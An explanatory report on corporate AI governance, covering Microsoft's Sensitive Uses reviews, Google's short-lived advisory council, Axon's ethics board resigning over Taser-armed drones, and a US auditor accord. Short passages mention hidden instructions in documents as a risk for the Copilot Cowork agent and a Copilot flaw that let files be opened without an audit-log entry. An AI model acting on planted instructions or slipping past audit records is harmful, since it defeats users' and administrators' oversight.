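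### How a project reaches Microsoft's reviewers

Microsoft calls its process for higher-risk projects Sensitive Uses review, and its Office of Responsible AI has run it since 2019. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), a project needs this review if someone could foreseeably use or misuse the AI in a way that would:

- have a consequential impact on a person's legal status or life opportunities, such as access to healthcare
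- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict or undermine a person's human rights

A benefit fraud score, a CV screener or a loan model would meet the first criterion. Employees must report such projects, and Microsoft trains salespeople as well as engineers to recognise them. Reviewers can therefore see a customer's request before anyone has built the system, which is earlier than experts get involved under most government rules.

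Microsoft has changed some of the committees over the years, but its descriptions agree on the main steps:

1. An employee reports the project. It goes to a Responsible AI Champion, a colleague in the same part of the business who advises on the company's AI rules.
2. The champion, the Office of Responsible AI and the project team gather the facts. They use the impact assessment and product documents, and look for guidance from similar past cases.
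3. The reviewers consult specialists elsewhere in Microsoft. If a case is new or particularly serious, they take it to the Sensitive Uses Panel, whose members work in engineering, research, human rights, policy, law and customer-facing roles.
4. The review team sets requirements that the project must meet to go ahead, on top of the rules for all Microsoft's AI. Microsoft can also turn the project down.

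Microsoft's review team includes people with backgrounds in data science, cybersecurity, engineering, law and social science, according to the company's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). The team can also impose requirements on a project, so it seems to have both competence and influence, a combination few government rules require.

Company reviewers and panel members are less independent because they all work for the company that will profit from the launch. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes an earlier version of the process in which senior leaders made the final decision on new, high-impact cases. Leaders with that power can enforce a refusal if they agree with the reviewers, but they can also overrule it if they disagree.

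Today the programme's leaders meet a council of senior executives every quarter and regularly brief a committee of the board of directors. These briefings are much more useful if at least one director can tell a sound test from a weak one. Microsoft describes the briefings but not the directors' technical knowledge.

### A growing caseload without published outcomes

Microsoft handled more than 450 Sensitive Uses cases between July 2025 and June 2026. It handled almost 150 in the 11 months to May 2023, so the monthly rate has nearly tripled. It has handled more than 1,900 since 2019.

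More than 30% of the latest cases involved AI agents or similarly autonomous systems. Nearly 30%, which would be about 135 cases, were systems that Microsoft built for particular customers. Roughly 28 of those concerned healthcare and life sciences, and 13 or 14 concerned financial services. These cases are closest to a hospital's or bank's decision to use AI, because reviewers can consider a specific customer and purpose.

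More products get a lighter check. Over the same year Microsoft conducted nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features before release. Employees answer a few factual questions, and software selects the requirements based on their answers. This saves experts' time but, as with Canada's questionnaire, a wrong answer can result in lighter requirements for a risky project. Microsoft has added quality checks on the answers but does not report how many errors they find.

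Microsoft breaks down the 450 cases by technology and industry, but not by outcome. A customer therefore can't tell how many projects went ahead unchanged, how many the reviewers altered and how many they refused.

The refusal rate alone would be hard to interpret. Suppose Microsoft refused nine of the 450, or 2%. The reviewers might be lenient, or employees might know the rules well enough to drop hopeless projects before reporting them. It would help more to know how many projects had to change substantially, and how close they were to launch at the time.

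### Products that the reviews changed

The clearest example is a police force that wanted face recognition for three purposes: checking drivers' identities at traffic stops, speeding up prison check-in, and verifying prisoners' identities as they moved around the building. The reviewers considered each use separately. They would not support the use at traffic stops because they thought neither the technology nor its safeguards could prevent serious harm from a wrong match. The customer then dropped that use.

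The reviewers allowed a trial inside the prison, where conditions are easier to control. The police had to keep people in control of the system, train the staff who used it and consult Microsoft again before extending its use. A reviewer with technical safety expertise can distinguish between settings in this way, which a general ban or approval does not allow.

Microsoft's *Governing AI* describes a similar case in California, where the company turned down a police department's request for real-time face recognition on body and dashboard cameras. Both decisions probably cost Microsoft revenue, so they are hard to dismiss as publicity, although the company gained some publicity by describing them later.

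Most of the published cases ended with a launch and extra safeguards:

| Product | Main risk | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Impression, which drafts the summary of a radiology report | The draft does not match the radiologist's findings | Off by default; a radiologist must review and sign the draft |
| Copilot Voice, a spoken chatbot | The software imitates a real person's voice | Blocks speech that differs too much from the approved voices |
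| Copilot Cowork, an office agent | Hidden instructions in documents; inaccurate work | User approval for sensitive actions; warnings about suspicious content |
| Copilot Health, a chatbot for health questions | Unreliable sources; missing details about the patient | Answers drawn from credible sources; follow-up questions |

The link between review and safeguards is strongest for Smart Impression. Microsoft writes that the product team added several layers of protection to meet the reviewers' requirements. Practising radiologists also helped test each release for specific errors, such as a draft that mentioned a finding absent from the report or omitted a finding's location in the body. Those tests matter because a radiologist who signs dozens of drafts a day may start to skim them.

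It is less clear what the review added to Copilot Cowork. The product team built some of the safeguards on top of existing ones in Microsoft's office software, and it might have done so without a review. Cowork asks the user before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. An employee who tells it to reply to every applicant may therefore have approved all the replies without reading any.

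Microsoft writes that tests of Cowork found "a higher degree of resistance" to attacks and other failures, but gives no figures and no baseline. The company did give figures for its Phi-4 Multimodal model, which inferred sensitive attributes, such as personality or country of origin, from people's voices in 27% of test prompts. Instructing the model not to do so reduced this to 0.4%. A customer could use figures like these to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable, and could repeat the test.

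Internal reviewers can also miss problems that outsiders find. Researchers outside Microsoft discovered that someone could use Copilot to open files without leaving the usual entry in the audit log, so an administrator who relied on the log would not have known. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security records, found no evidence of harm to customers and fixed the fault. Microsoft does not say whether Copilot's earlier reviews had covered the audit log.

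### Microsoft as a deployer

Microsoft also uses AI on its own staff and customers, so it faces some of the same decisions as a bank or any other large employer. Its 2026 rules include, for the first time, a chapter on deploying AI applications that other companies built.

A team that wants to use such an application first studies what the developer has disclosed about its purpose and limits. It checks whether the planned use is sensitive and needs a review, or is restricted and cannot go ahead. The team then assesses how the application could fail in that setting, reduces the risks, and records the remaining risks and why it is proceeding despite them. It lists the application in an internal register and prepares an incident plan. The people who supervise the application need training and a way to override or stop it, much as the EU will require of deployers of high-risk systems.

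In the human resources department, for example, advisers use Copilot to help answer employees' questions about benefits and policies. Copilot summarises cases and drafts replies from a knowledge base that covers 120 countries. The department reports that it handles 20% more cases, and 72% of advisers use the software each month. The main safeguard is that an adviser reviews and finalises each reply.

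Microsoft does not report how many drafts contained mistakes or how many of those mistakes the advisers caught. It has reason to check, because its researchers found that people who used AI for a task reported less critical thinking. Microsoft could plant errors in a few drafts and count how many the advisers catch.

Microsoft's marketing department has a safeguard that depends less on staff attention. Automated tests check whether its customer chatbot's answers match the source material, and the team halts deployment if the results fall below a set standard. The team also releases changes to some visitors first and can reverse them. But the quality of the tests depends on the questions in them, so someone who knows what customers ask needs to help write them.

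All of Microsoft's published examples involve its own software, which is covered by its rules for developers rather than the new chapter. They therefore don't show what happens when another vendor refuses to disclose its training data or test results, a common problem for public buyers. Microsoft also employs thousands of engineers, so an insurer or retailer that copied its rules might lack the staff to apply them.

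### Google's nine-day council

Some companies have also asked outsiders for advice. On 26 March 2019, Google's president of global affairs announced a council of eight people to advise the company on difficult questions such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning (Walker, 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*). The members included computer scientists, a mathematician, a behavioural economist, a philosopher, a former diplomat and the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

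The council was to hold four meetings that year, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions. Time reported that within a week one invitee had declined and Google staff had petitioned against another. On 4 April Google ended the council, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment". The company promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions but did not name a replacement. The council would have supplemented Google's existing internal process for applying its AI principles.

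Google apparently closed the council before its first meeting, so nobody can know whether the company would have followed the council's advice. The episode shows that expertise alone does not give an advisory body authority. Google's staff also had to accept the members as legitimate, and the company announced the members before finding out whether staff would accept them.

The council might have had little effect on products even if it had lasted. With four meetings planned for the year, it could have discussed general principles or examined a few systems closely, but it could not have followed many from design to launch. By comparison, Microsoft's internal reviewers now handle more than eight cases a week.

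### What Axon's board achieved before it broke up

Axon makes Taser weapons and police body cameras, so its customers are mainly public bodies. Its AI Ethics Board lasted four years and affected several products. In its own report, the board described eleven outside members with backgrounds in AI, computer science, privacy, policing, civil liberties and public policy. By 2022 it had twelve.

Axon's AI ethics board could only advise, but in 2019 the company followed its recommendation not to put face recognition on body cameras. Axon also withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). The members stayed on the board knowing that Axon had rejected some of their other advice.

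The board then spent more than a year considering a drone armed with a Taser. Axon proposed a small trial in which police would use the drone only where it might save them from firing a gun. The board voted 8 to 4 against the trial but recommended controls in case Axon went ahead. The members were starting work on a public report when, on 2 June 2022, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a plan to place armed drones in schools and other public places, with cameras and AI to help detect attacks.

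The board had never considered that use. Its chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup that he had "begged" the chief executive, Rick Smith, not to announce the plan without consulting the board, as its operating principles required. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that nine of the twelve members resigned on 6 June. They objected partly on technical grounds and partly over surveillance and race, and they saw no realistic chance that the drone would solve the problem of mass shootings.

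Axon paused the project the same day (Balsamo, 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone after 9 members of its ethics board resign*). In a statement published by Police Magazine, Smith acknowledged that Axon's enthusiasm had "led us to move quickly" and described the school drone as "an idea, not a product". Axon had a serious argument for continuing to explore the technology, based on its estimate that police could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of the fatal shootings it analysed. Axon did not share details of the analysis when The Markup asked about it, so outsiders could not check whether a drone would have arrived in time or worked.

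The resignations paused Axon's research for a while, which the vote had not done, because they made the disagreement public. But the members could resign only once, and Axon lost little when it later resumed the research because most of the people who had objected no longer had a formal role.

In September 2022 Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders. It advises on "a limited number of products per year". Axon calls the council independent, although an Axon executive vice president leads it. In 2023 The Markup found no public reports or operating principles for the council on Axon's website, and the old board's reports were no longer there. Axon declined to make the council's members available for interviews and did not answer directly when asked whether they were advising on the drone.

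By then Axon had bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian company that makes drones for police and military use. Axon told The Markup that the armed drone was still at an early stage, that it had nothing for sale, and that any such technology would need substantial ethical safeguards.

Axon has also returned to face recognition. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that look for about 7,000 people on a "high risk" watch list, according to the Associated Press. A former chair of Axon's old ethics board told the Associated Press that he was concerned. The Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) describes a limited trial of whether the technology works and is practical. Axon (2025) wrote that it was proceeding carefully, with insights from its new council, and would use the results to plan later tests, including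 in the United States.

Axon may have good reasons to reconsider a decision after six years, especially if the software is now more accurate. But the old board published its reasoning, so police forces and legislators could judge it. For the Edmonton trial, they know only that the new council contributed "insights", which could mean support, objections or a list of conditions.

### The December deadline for AI developers

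At the US government's request, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The deadlines implement an accord that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, describes as nonbinding. The accord covers developers and a chipmaker, but not the firms and public bodies that use their products. An auditor could find a language model safe to release without learning how well it ranks job applicants or what share of a benefit office's fraud flags would be correct. The companies will also choose and pay their own auditors, so the value of the audits depends heavily on what the auditors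 can see and publish.

### Are these bodies for show?

Critics have good reason to distrust company ethics boards, because a company can appoint its advisers, choose their questions, ignore the answers and still benefit from their reputations. Max Isaacs, a lawyer at the Policing Project who worked with Axon's old board, told The Markup that relying on companies to set up such boards was "very problematic". Ryan Calo, one of the members who resigned, valued the ethical advice but thought the law had to set limits on what companies may do.

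Yet Microsoft gave up police work and Axon kept face recognition off its cameras for years, which would not be expected if their reviewers were only for show. The companies might have made the same choices without advice, since the technology was less mature and many people opposed it. But Microsoft's separate decisions on traffic stops and prisons suggest its reviewers did more than avoid bad publicity, because an outright refusal would have been simpler.

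The drone is a harder test because Axon's chief executive strongly favoured it. The board had competent members, had studied a related proposal for more than a year and had given a clear answer, but Axon still bypassed the board. Advice from such bodies may therefore have the most influence while managers are undecided and the least when a senior leader is committed to a product, even though an independent objection would be most valuable then. These few cases cannot establish a general rule, but Australian officials behaved in much the same way when they kept Robodebt going after ministers had defended it.

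Companies also decide which cases the public hears about. Microsoft's latest report describes two products from its Sensitive Uses reviews in detail, Copilot Cowork and Copilot Health, both of which became available to users. Microsoft could have published these two examples whether reviewers had substantially changed ten of the year's 450 cases or 400, so they do not show how often reviews lead to substantial changes. A company might protect a customer's privacy by leaving out a refusal, or protect itself by leaving out a weak review, and readers cannot tell which happened.

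Microsoft could resolve much of this doubt by publishing the outcomes of its reviews, without naming customers, and letting an outside expert re-examine a random sample. In the meantime, before a public body buys a system that went through such a review, it can ask the vendor for the reviewers' requirements and the test results that showed the product met them, and make both a condition of the contract.
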